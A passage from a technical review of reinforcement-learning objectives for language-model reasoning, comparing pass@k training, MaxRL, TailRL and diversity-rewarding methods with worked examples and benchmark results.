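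Entropy stayed higher during Pass@k Training and rose after step 200. This doesn't require a special reward for variety. Cui and colleagues found that the updates that reduce entropy are strongest on easier problems, which pass@k training gives little weight to.

### A less noisy advantage

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, compare these methods and find a weakness in PKPO. In the version used in PKPO's experiments, a rollout's signal is never negative. The gradient estimate is still right on average, but each update pushes the model towards whichever successes it happened to sample, which makes training noisier.

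The usual remedy is to subtract the average signal of the other rollouts. That would bias the gradient here, because each rollout also affects the others' signals: a success counts for less when another rollout in the set has succeeded too. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate the other signals with the rollout in question left out. They call their method MaxPO, and its advantage has a simple form:

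average best reward in sets that include the rollout − average best reward in sets that leave it out

With two correct rollouts out of eight and k = 4, a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.571 = 0.43 and a wrong one has 0.714 − 0.857 = −0.14. These are again GRPO's advantages multiplied by the same factor, about 0.25. For rewards of 1 and 0, MaxPO and Pass@k Training update the policy in the same direction as GRPO on any one problem, and only the size of the update differs.

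Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five maths benchmarks. MaxPO improved average pass@256 over PKPO by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Llama model, estimated gradient noise was 77% lower by the end of training. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts, so MaxPO mostly benefits users who can check many attempts.

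### Too little signal at both ends

Training for pass@k stops improving a model on a problem once the model solves it often enough. With eight rollouts and k = 4, Pass@k Training gives no signal when five or more are correct, because every set of four then contains a success. But a model that is right five times in eight is still not good enough for someone with only one attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose blending the advantages from Pass@k Training with ordinary ones.

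The objective also doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because groups in which every attempt fails still produce no update. At p = 0.01, the weight for k = 8 is close to its maximum, but 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

Graded rewards can help when partial success is possible. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming-contest problems with GRPO. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. Rewarding only complete solutions lowered pass@1 to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%. A lack of reward signal would have left the model roughly where it started, so something else must have gone wrong in that run. To recover the lost coverage, they optimise max@k, with a correction for rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. This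 raised max@k by up to 3.7 points over the alternatives.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing exploration but unsuitable as an objective, and recommends separate methods for exploration. The main reason is that the gradient of pass@k on any one problem points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1, so it can't direct the model toward anything new on that problem. The advantages above confirm this. But a model trains on many problems at once, and changing the problems' relative weights can change the direction of the overall update. The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that this can matter a great deal.

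### How raising pass@k can lower pass@1

The same reweighting can lower average pass@1, as PKPO did on maths and programming, even though raising pass@k on a single problem always raises pass@1 on that problem. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to the parameters that problems share. Two problems interfere negatively if a small update that improves performance on one worsens it on the other.

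The simplest example has one easy and one hard problem that look almost identical to the model but need opposite answers. The model is right 86% of the time on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one. With k = 10, the hard problem has a weight of 3.88 and the easy one about 0.0000002, so the update depends almost entirely on the hard problem. After one large step, success on the hard problem rises to about 21% and success on the easy one falls to about 72%. Average pass@1 drops from 48% to 46%, while average pass@10 rises from 83% to 95%. The drop on the easy problem barely affects pass@10, because ten attempts at 72% still almost always include a success.

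For any number of problems, Barakat and colleagues give each problem x an *agreement score* a(x). This is the inner product of the problem's own gradient of p with the average gradient over all problems. A positive score means that improving this problem also tends to improve average pass@1. If w(x) is the problem's pass@k weight, then

inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients = average of w(x) × a(x)

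If the result is negative, a small enough step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. Without the weights, the average agreement score can't be negative, because it equals the squared length of the average gradient. The two objectives therefore conflict only if some problems have negative scores and pass@k gives those problems enough weight. A larger k makes this more likely if the problems with negative scores are also the hard ones.

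Barakat and colleagues looked for this pattern in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on MATH problems. For the 8B Llama model, they selected 86 hard problems that it solved less than 10% of the time and 464 easy ones that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. Weighting the scores for pass@k changed their average from positive to negative. The same happened with the 7B Qwen model, on 29 hard and 627 easy problems. But leaving out problems of medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, and the gradients covered only the model's last hidden layer.

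They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8, updating a small set of added parameters, and tested it on all 500 problems in MATH500. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
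| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points, more than pass@8 gained. The gradients began to conflict early, before most of the fall, which fits the explanation well. But all five runs optimised pass@8, so they don't show how pass@1 would have changed under ordinary training from the same starting point. The gradient estimates are also uncertain for the hardest problems, which matter most here. For a problem with p = 0.01, 32 samples include no correct answer 72% of the time.

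Other training sets may show no conflict. Barakat and colleagues prove that if no two problems interfere negatively, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients can't conflict at any k. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Pass@k Training raised the 7B model's pass@1 on Enigmata by more than ordinary training did, while the 32B model lost less than a point. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights, or reducing the weights of problems that conflict with the rest, but leave testing these ideas in full training runs to future work. Switching back to the ordinary objective late in training has more support so far, since it preserved or improved pass@1 in experiments by Walder and Karkhanis and by Chen and colleagues.

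## Replacing average success with its logarithm

Training for pass@k requires choosing k in advance, and the signal from a problem fades once the model solves it fairly often. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes MaxRL, which avoids both problems. Ordinary RLVR maximises the average success probability p over the training problems, while MaxRL maximises the average of log p.

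The logarithm measures relative improvement. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to log p, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 1. In ordinary training the second improvement counts fifty times as much as the first.

The idea comes from supervised learning, where developers usually train an image classifier to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. This is called maximum likelihood training. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it would be the natural goal for reasoning too, and that people use reinforcement learning only because they can't differentiate through the sampling of a solution.

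### A sum over every k

The logarithm has a standard expansion:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so raising log p raises a sum of pass@k over every k, with each term weighted by 1/k.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. The weight 1/k cancels the factor k, so summing over all k multiplies the gradient of p by 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ... = 1/p. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the gradient of p for that problem is therefore multiplied by 100.

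A limited number of rollouts can't provide an estimate of the whole infinite sum, so MaxRL stops after T terms. The weight is then

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

With T = 1 this is the ordinary objective, and as T grows it approaches 1/p.

### Dividing by the number of successes

Suppose K of N rollouts are correct. For each correct rollout, the basic REINFORCE algorithm computes the gradient that would make that rollout more likely. It then adds up these gradients and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K is zero. If two of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16.

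Dividing by N only changes the scale, because N is the same for every problem. K tends to be small on hard problems and large on easy ones, so dividing by it changes which problems the training favours. The proof is short:

1. If at least one rollout is correct, the average gradient over the correct ones is, in expectation, the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p.
2. The chance that at least one rollout is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
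3. Multiplying the two gives the truncated weight above, with T = N.

Extra rollouts therefore make the estimate of the objective less noisy in both methods, but REINFORCE's objective stays fixed, while MaxRL's also moves closer to log p. For a problem with p = 0.01, MaxRL's weight is 3.9 with four rollouts, 14.9 with 16 and 72 with 128.

The version of MaxRL that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice changes one line of GRPO. To compute the advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, MaxRL gives the correct rollout an advantage of 7 and the wrong ones −1, while GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38. With seven correct, MaxRL gives the correct ones 0.14 and the wrong one −1, while GRPO gives 0.38 and −2.65.

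Subtracting the mean while skipping groups with no success removes the last term of the sum, so N rollouts give N − 1 terms. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same result. With two rollouts per problem, only one term remains, and MaxRL is the same as ordinary training.

### An earlier analysis

Much of this theory predates MaxRL. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied methods in which a rollout's advantage depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other rollouts are correct. They showed that each of these methods maximises the average of some function of p. For REINFORCE the function is p itself, and for GRPO with large groups it is close to the arcsine of √p.

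They also analysed a form of rejection sampling that averages the gradients of the correct rollouts and skips the problem if there are none. This is the MaxRL estimator before the mean is subtracted, and their formula for a finite group equals the truncated sum plus a constant. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Their contribution is mainly the pass@k interpretation, the practical version and the experiments.

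Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other increasing function, to plain p. All of these functions have the same maximum on a single problem, so a flexible enough model trained to the optimum would solve every problem under any of them. The choice can still affect how training reaches that optimum, and which problems a model with limited capacity fails to solve.

They also object to using the name "maximum likelihood" for log p when several answers are correct. The name suits maths problems with one correct final answer, because Tajwar and colleagues treat the reasoning as a hidden step towards that answer. It suits programming less well, because many programs can pass the same tests.

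### The weight on each problem

The table shows how much each objective multiplies the gradient of p:

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | about 10 | 2 | about 10 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Pass@16 | 13.8 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Full logarithm | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

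The usual formula for GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), gives the figures for very large groups. The figures for 16 rollouts come from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. They are much lower when p is near 0 or 1, because the answers in most groups are then all right or all wrong. At p = 0.01, MaxRL's weight is therefore about four times GRPO's when both use 16 rollouts.

GRPO also favours very easy problems. It gives a problem the model solves 99% of the time the same weight as one it solves 1% of the time, and more weight than one it solves half the time. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to falling pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the overtraining experiments, in which training on problems the model already solved tended to reduce coverage.

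The size of the update depends on both the weight and the gradient of p, which is small when p is near 0 or 1. With one right and one wrong answer, the update to the right answer's logit is the weight times p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99, large-group GRPO gives updates of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10, while the full logarithm gives 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier, where they could compute log p exactly. GRPO's gradients were largest for images with p near 0.5, and MaxRL's for images with p near zero. The untrained classifier started with p at about 0.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved it, but MaxRL with at least 1,024 rollouts per image nearly matched exact maximum likelihood training.

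### Mazes and school maths

The maze experiments tested what happens when training data never runs out. Tajwar and colleagues generated a million 17 × 17 mazes. They gave a small transformer with about 3 million parameters brief supervised training, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a path. They varied the number of rollouts per maze from 4 to 128 and tested on 256 new mazes. RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each rollout with the average of the others, did worse with 128 rollouts than MaxRL with 4. GRPO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 16.

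For the opposite case, they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, for 50 epochs on GSM8K with 128 rollouts per problem. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them after about 30, and was still improving when training ended.

The table compares the methods in both settings, with results as percentages. The maze figures come from runs that used less compute, with smaller batches and 128 rollouts.

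| | Mazes: pass@1 | Mazes: pass@256 | GSM8K: pass@1 | GSM8K: pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO with k = 16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On the maze task, 255 extra attempts add only 3.4 points to the GRPO model's score, so the model must solve about 40% of the mazes nearly every time and almost never solve the rest.

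On GSM8K, the methods score similarly with one attempt per problem, but the gap is large with 1,024 attempts. Some of that gap probably comes from the length of the run. Stopping GRPO at its peak would have avoided 40 more epochs of training on problems it had already learned.

On GSM8K, MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, the measure PKPO directly optimises, by 60.3% to 53.6%. The difference in how they weight problems may explain this. Pass@16 training gives a problem almost no weight once p reaches 0.5, while MaxRL's weight never falls below 1. With 128 rollouts, MaxRL also gives a problem with p = 0.01 about five times as much weight as pass@16 training does.

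### Competition maths

In their largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 maths problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested both models on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL achieved higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL's coverage.

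MaxRL keeps some of its advantage without such a verifier. With majority voting over thousands of samples, the 4B model trained with MaxRL scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME, compared with 7.0% for both GRPO and the base model. On MATH-500, MaxRL's lead over GRPO was smaller, 74.0% to 72.4%.

Tajwar and colleagues also sampled 4,096 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem from the three versions of the 4B model. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The GRPO version solved 22 of those and one other. The MaxRL version solved all 24 of these problems and three more, for a total of 27.

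They take those three problems as a sign that MaxRL can develop abilities the base model lacks, but the evidence is weak. The model produced 15 correct solutions to them in 12,288 attempts. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would produce about 12 correct answers.

They also found that the 15 solutions had high perplexity under the base model, meaning that it was unlikely to write them. But they compared these with wrong solutions that the base model had written, which naturally have low perplexity. Wrong solutions from the MaxRL model would have been a better comparison, because they would show whether all of that model's writing has high perplexity under the base model.

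### Why coverage survives

On any one problem, MaxRL's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a single factor, so MaxRL doesn't favour rare correct solutions. In the three-answer model with small exact steps, the likelier correct answer, A, therefore increases its lead over the other, B, along the same path as before.

MaxRL does move more slowly along the last part of that path. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% takes about 50 steps of size 1 with the full logarithm but about eight with large-group GRPO, because GRPO's weight grows as the problem becomes easier. In a run of fixed length, B may therefore survive longer under MaxRL.

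This can't be the main reason for the better coverage. RLOO puts no extra weight on easy problems either, yet its pass@1024 on GSM8K was 48.5%, almost the same as GRPO's. RLOO and GRPO both give a problem with p = 0.01 the same weight as one with p = 0.99, whereas MaxRL with 128 rollouts gives the harder problem about 70 times as much weight as the easier one.

That difference matters when problems compete for the same parameters. Suppose a change to the model would raise p from 0.5 to almost 1 on one problem and lower it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on another. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of solving the second problem would fall from nearly 100% to about 10%. The objectives value the change as follows:

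| Objective | Gain on the first problem | Loss on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| MaxRL, 128 terms | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Full logarithm | 0.69 | 4.61 |

Ordinary training would make this change. MaxRL with 16 terms would too, although it weights the loss about 15 times as heavily as ordinary training does. MaxRL with 128 terms would not. The best explanation is therefore that MaxRL makes training less likely to trade success on hard problems for success on easier ones, and that this effect is stronger with more rollouts.

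In the GSM8K run, GRPO and RLOO pushed most training problems towards success rates of 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over the whole range. In all the language-model and maze runs, MaxRL also found at least one correct rollout for a larger share of training problems, so more of them kept contributing to the updates.

The Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL also wrote longer solutions and kept higher token entropy than those trained with GRPO, which may have helped. None of these experiments counted distinct correct solutions to the same problem, so MaxRL may keep more problems solvable while the model still loses methods for solving each one, as the PPO model did on Countdown.

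### Beyond the logarithm

If a weight of 1/p works better than a weight of 1, a steeper weight might work better still. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary training, γ = 1 gives the full logarithm, and γ > 1 favours hard problems even more. Each member has a truncated version that can be estimated without bias from N rollouts.

γ determines how strongly training responds to a group that contains a correct rollout by luck. The table shows the multiplier on the average gradient of the correct rollouts for a group of 16 with one correct rollout. If all 16 are correct, the multiplier is 1 for every γ.

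| γ | Multiplier with one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 (MaxRL) | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 |

With γ = 2, the largest updates come from a single success, which makes training noisy. Zheng argues that the best γ depends on this noise, on the evaluation measure and on how easily training can change p on each problem, so the γ that comes closest to the logarithm is not necessarily the best. Zheng supports this with derivations and stylised examples, not training runs.

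Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with γ = 0.5 under the same training settings. MaxRL scored about 20 points higher at pass@2048 on GSM8K, and matched or beat γ = 0.5 with Qwen3-4B. Zheng warns that in such comparisons a larger effective step can look like a better objective, because changing γ also changes the size of the updates.

### Graded rewards

MaxRL was designed for answers that are either right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats every reward level as a separate pass mark and maximises the average log-probability of exceeding it. When rewards are only 0 or 1, TailRL is exactly MaxRL.

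At each reward level, the rollouts that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The last three share the credit for levels up to 0.2, so each gets 0.067. The best rollout also gets all the credit for levels from 0.2 to 1, which brings its total to 0.867. Its reward is five times that of each rollout that earned 0.2, but its credit is 13 times as large.

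In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to make slow C++ programs faster. A correct rewrite earned a reward equal to its speed-up, and a wrong one earned nothing, so copying the original program earned a safe reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or RLOO learned to copy the original. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more wrong programs than they did, but its average reward reached 2.92. On test programs, the best of its 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

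RLOO therefore achieved a lower average reward, even though average reward was its objective. It converged on copying before it had learned from the rare rewrites that earned higher rewards, so the problem was not a trade-off between accuracy and variety.

In a maze experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues started from models that found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time. TailRL learned from the weakest models, but GRPO and RLOO did not do so reliably. With better starting models, all three methods learned well and TailRL's advantage shrank.

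### Results from other work

TailRL's results favour the same approach as MaxRL's, but the two papers share several authors, so they are not independent tests. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares MaxRL with REINFORCE in a different set-up that mixes reinforcement learning with a small share of midtraining, the stage that normally follows pretraining. MaxRL had higher maths coverage in all six versions of the experiment, but REINFORCE had slightly higher maths accuracy in the main comparison (24.81% against 23.99%). Across the six versions, REINFORCE also did better on two sets of science questions and predicted held-out text more accurately.

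This comparison supports the claim that MaxRL improves coverage, but not the claim that it does so without reducing accuracy. It also omits GRPO, so the evidence for large gains over GRPO still comes from the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues.

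## Extra reward for rare or different correct solutions

Pass@k training and MaxRL change how much each problem counts, but they give every correct solution to a problem the same advantage. To protect a rare method directly, training has to reward some correct solutions more than others, which requires a way to tell which solutions are different. Some researchers use the model's own probabilities, and others compare final answers or ask a second model to judge. A related approach specifies the distribution over solutions that the policy should reach.

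### One rare method among six correct solutions

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains five correct solutions that use algebra, one correct solution that uses a diagram, and two wrong solutions. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so plain GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The algebra solutions therefore get five times as much total advantage as the diagram solution.

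Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by the share of the group that has the same outcome:

scaled reward = r / max(share, ε)

The constant ε limits the reward for very rare outcomes. GRPO then standardises the scaled rewards as usual. If each method counts as an outcome and ε is 0.1, each algebra solution gets 1 / 0.625 = 1.6 and the diagram solution gets 1 / 0.125 = 8. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.37, which gives these advantages:

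| | Plain GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Each algebra solution | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| The diagram solution | 0.58 | 2.54 |
| Each wrong solution | −1.73 | −0.85 |

The algebra solutions now have a negative advantage even though they are correct. If the group contains m different correct methods, any method that makes up more than 1/m of the rollouts gets a negative advantage. The update therefore counteracts the feedback that makes the likelier of two correct answers even more likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that under exact gradients, a softmax policy ends up giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. If rewards are 1 or 0, the correct outcomes become equally likely.

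The method relies heavily on a single rollout. If the diagram solution reached the right answer by luck, training reinforces its mistake more than four times as strongly as GRPO would, and makes sound algebra less likely. Raising ε to 0.2 lowers the diagram solution's advantage slightly, to 2.34, and brings the algebra solutions' advantage close to zero.

### Rewarding solutions that the model finds unlikely

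The model's own probabilities can measure how rare a solution is with little extra compute, because training already computes them. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used this measure to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a lucky guess can't pass.

They first trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with plain GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and compared the probability of each sampled correct proof before and after training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the starting model when given up to 16 attempts, but worse when given hundreds.

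Their *unlikeliness reward* ranks the G rollouts in a group from most to least likely, with the likeliest at rank 0. A correct proof then earns

r = 1 − β × (G − rank) / G

and a wrong one still earns 0. With β = 0.25 and 32 rollouts, the likeliest proof earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns 0.99.

This changes little in the group of eight. If the five algebra solutions are the most likely rollouts and the diagram solution comes next, the diagram solution's advantage rises from 0.58 to 0.79, while the average for algebra falls to 0.53. The algebra solutions together still get more than three times as much advantage as the diagram solution, so in the three-answer model algebra's lead would keep growing, but more slowly.

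The unlikeliness reward still noticeably increased coverage. With 32 attempts per theorem, the untrained model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems. A model learning with plain GRPO proved 7,860 during training, and one learning with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,023. On the held-out theorems, the model trained with the unlikeliness reward had slightly lower pass@1 and pass@2 than the one trained with plain GRPO.

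He and colleagues got almost as much improvement from a simpler change, taking two gradient steps on each batch instead of one. The model then proved 8,008 theorems without any reward for rarity. Their explanation is that the first step pushes the likely proofs past the clipping limit, so the second acts mainly on unlikely ones. Adding the rarity reward to the second step raised the total to 8,065. All these variants also used a KL penalty five times as large as in the plain run. In a control run, the larger penalty alone stopped pass@k from falling at large k but barely improved on the starting model.

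In a larger run, the combined recipe raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. The gain on miniF2F, a standard set of formal maths problems, was smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%.

As with VEPO's bonus, a solution's low probability can reflect its length or odd wording instead of a new idea. He and colleagues found that the number of unique proofs per step fell early in training and then recovered, but renaming a variable also makes a proof unique, so the recovery doesn't establish that the model found new ideas.

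*Differential smoothing*, from Gai and colleagues, uses log-probabilities instead of ranks, and treats correct and wrong solutions in opposite ways:

correct solution: A − γ₁ × log π(y)

wrong solution: A + γ₂ × log π(y)

Here A is GRPO's advantage and π(y) is the probability of the whole solution. Because log π(y) is negative, an unlikely correct solution gets a larger bonus and an unlikely wrong one a larger penalty. The reasoning is that variety is useful only among correct solutions.

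The theory behind the method makes it clear how strong the bonus should be. With a KL penalty of weight β and a bonus of −γ × log π for correct answers under the base model, the optimal policy changes the ratio R between two correct answers to

R^(1 − γ/β)

In the three-answer model, where A starts three times as likely as B, the ratio of A to B becomes 1.73 if γ is half of β and 1 if they are equal. If γ is larger than β, B would become more common than A.

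This bonus also depends on the solution's length. For Countdown, Gai and colleagues set γ₁ to 0.03, so a correct solution with a log-probability of −10 gets a bonus of 0.3. At the same setting, a correct 1,000-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 would get a bonus of 6.7, which would far outweigh GRPO's advantage.

With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, differential smoothing raised pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at every k. On five maths benchmarks, the gains over GRPO ranged from 0.2% to 2.9% at pass@1 and from 0.5% to 6.7% at pass@64, depending on the model and benchmark. Compared with the base model, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher at one attempt but 3.8 points lower at 8,192, while differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher at one attempt and 1.6 points higher at 8,192. Differential smoothing also beat the unlikeliness reward on MATH500 and Countdown at every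 k tested, even after Gai and colleagues had tried several settings for that reward.

Variety can help more when problems have more correct solutions. Gai and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, where problems averaged 15.7 different solutions. It lowered pass@8 by 6% on maths problems, which averaged 3.7 solutions, and by 9% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5.

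### An even split between correct solutions

Lochab and colleagues start from the policy they want, which spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions. One argument for it is robustness. If a policy gives A 0.75 and B 0.25 and A stops working, only 0.25 is left, whereas an even split keeps 0.50 whichever one fails. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log p − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

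where p is the success probability, q is the policy's distribution among correct solutions, and u is the even distribution. The first term is MaxRL's objective. The divergence in the second is zero for an even split, 0.14 for a split of 75 to 25, and 0.94 for 96 to 4. It grows without limit as one solution disappears.

In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to the n correct rollouts in a group, but divides it differently. Each correct rollout gets the share

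w = (1 − τ)/n + τ × v / Σv, with v = 1/π(y)

Suppose each algebra solution in the group of eight is five times as likely as the diagram solution, and τ is 0.5. The advantages become 0.46 for each algebra solution and 1.15 for the diagram solution. The algebra solutions together still get twice as much as the diagram solution, and even with τ = 1 the two methods would only get equal totals. In the three-answer model, the practical update can therefore slow the growth of A's lead, or stop it at τ = 1, but on average it can't restore an even split. The objective would restore an even split, but UCPO redistributes the advantages after GRPO has subtracted the mean reward, which removes the effect that would reduce A's lead.

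Real solutions also differ in probability by far more than a factor of five. If the tokens of two 1,000-token solutions have typical probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, one solution is about 290,000 times as likely as the other. Unless the calculation corrects for length, nearly all of the τ part goes to the least likely solution, whatever its method. Splitting probability evenly between texts also favors methods that can be written in more ways. If there are 1,000 ways to write the algebra solution and ten ways to write the diagram solution, algebra gets 99% of the probability.

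Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO and five methods meant to preserve variety. The table gives average pass@1 and then average pass@64 over five maths benchmarks, in per cent. The last column shows the best of the five methods by pass@64, which was Pass@k Training for the first model and the entropy-based advantage of Cheng and colleagues for the other two.

| | GRPO | UCPO | Best of the other methods |
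|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 | 35.1 / 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 46.4 / 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 32.1 / 72.4 |

UCPO's pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO's but less than a point higher than the best alternative's. Its advantage over the alternatives was clearer in pass@1, although on the smallest model its pass@1 was still two points lower than GRPO's.

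They also measured variety among correct solutions by calculating the share of each solution's mathematical expressions that appeared in none of the others. The average was 0.215 with UCPO, 0.182 with GRPO and at most 0.187 with the other methods. This metric comes closer to measuring differences in method than token entropy does, though a model could also raise it by adding unnecessary equations.

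### Counting final answers

Final answers are much easier to compare than whole solutions. Song and colleagues used a program that treats mathematically equal answers as the same. Even with many samples, their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so keeping a count for each answer is practical.

Their method for encouraging exploration over the whole run adds a bonus to the advantage, based on N, the number of times the model has already given this answer to this question:

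bonus = c × (min(1, 1/√N) − b₀)

With b₀ = 0.5, the bonus is positive until the answer has appeared four times and negative after that. An earlier version without b₀ helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect it kept sending the model back to answers already known to be wrong. To encourage variety within a batch, they instead subtract an amount proportional to the number of other rollouts in the group with the same answer.

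Either bonus would be easy to exploit by changing the final number but not the reasoning. The researchers therefore exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so training adjusts only the reasoning.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and Qwen2.5-7B on 3,840 harder problems, with three runs per method. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the penalty for repeats and the bonus for historically rare answers both beat GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32. The penalty preserved more pass@k at larger k by the end of training, while models trained with the bonus solved more training questions.

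Like answer entropy, however, these bonuses can't distinguish between different ways of reaching the right answer. In the group of eight, all six correct solutions end in the same number and get the same penalty for repetition, whether they use algebra or a diagram. Two different wrong answers get no penalty. The measurements on Qwen2.5-7B fit this. On questions the model had already solved, a batch of eight contained about 2.28 different answers with or without the penalty, which increased variety only on unsolved questions. The penalty raised the token entropy of wrong solutions from 0.096 to 0.153, but that of correct ones only from 0.080 to 0.086.

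Varying the wrong answers still helps on an unsolved question, because one of the new answers may be right. It also counters a loss of variety caused by ordinary training. Song and colleagues found that on questions it had never solved, a model trained with GRPO tried fewer different answers than the base model. By the end of training, it had solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples. GRPO gets no signal from a question the model has never solved, so the narrowing evidently came from concentrating on the right answers to other questions.

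Inverse probability scaling has no effect on a problem with one right answer if the outcome is defined as the final answer. The six correct rollouts in the group would each get a reward of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, and standardising the rewards would give the same advantages as GRPO. The method needs tasks with correct outcomes that can be told apart.

### Matching a target distribution

Inverse probability scaling and flow-based methods both aim to make the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward. Flow-based methods build this aim into the objective by specifying a target distribution over outcomes and training the policy to match it, usually with extra components such as a learned normalising constant. FlowRL (2025) applies this idea to reasoning in language models. In principle, a policy trained this way shouldn't collapse, because always giving the same correct answer would leave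 it far from the target.

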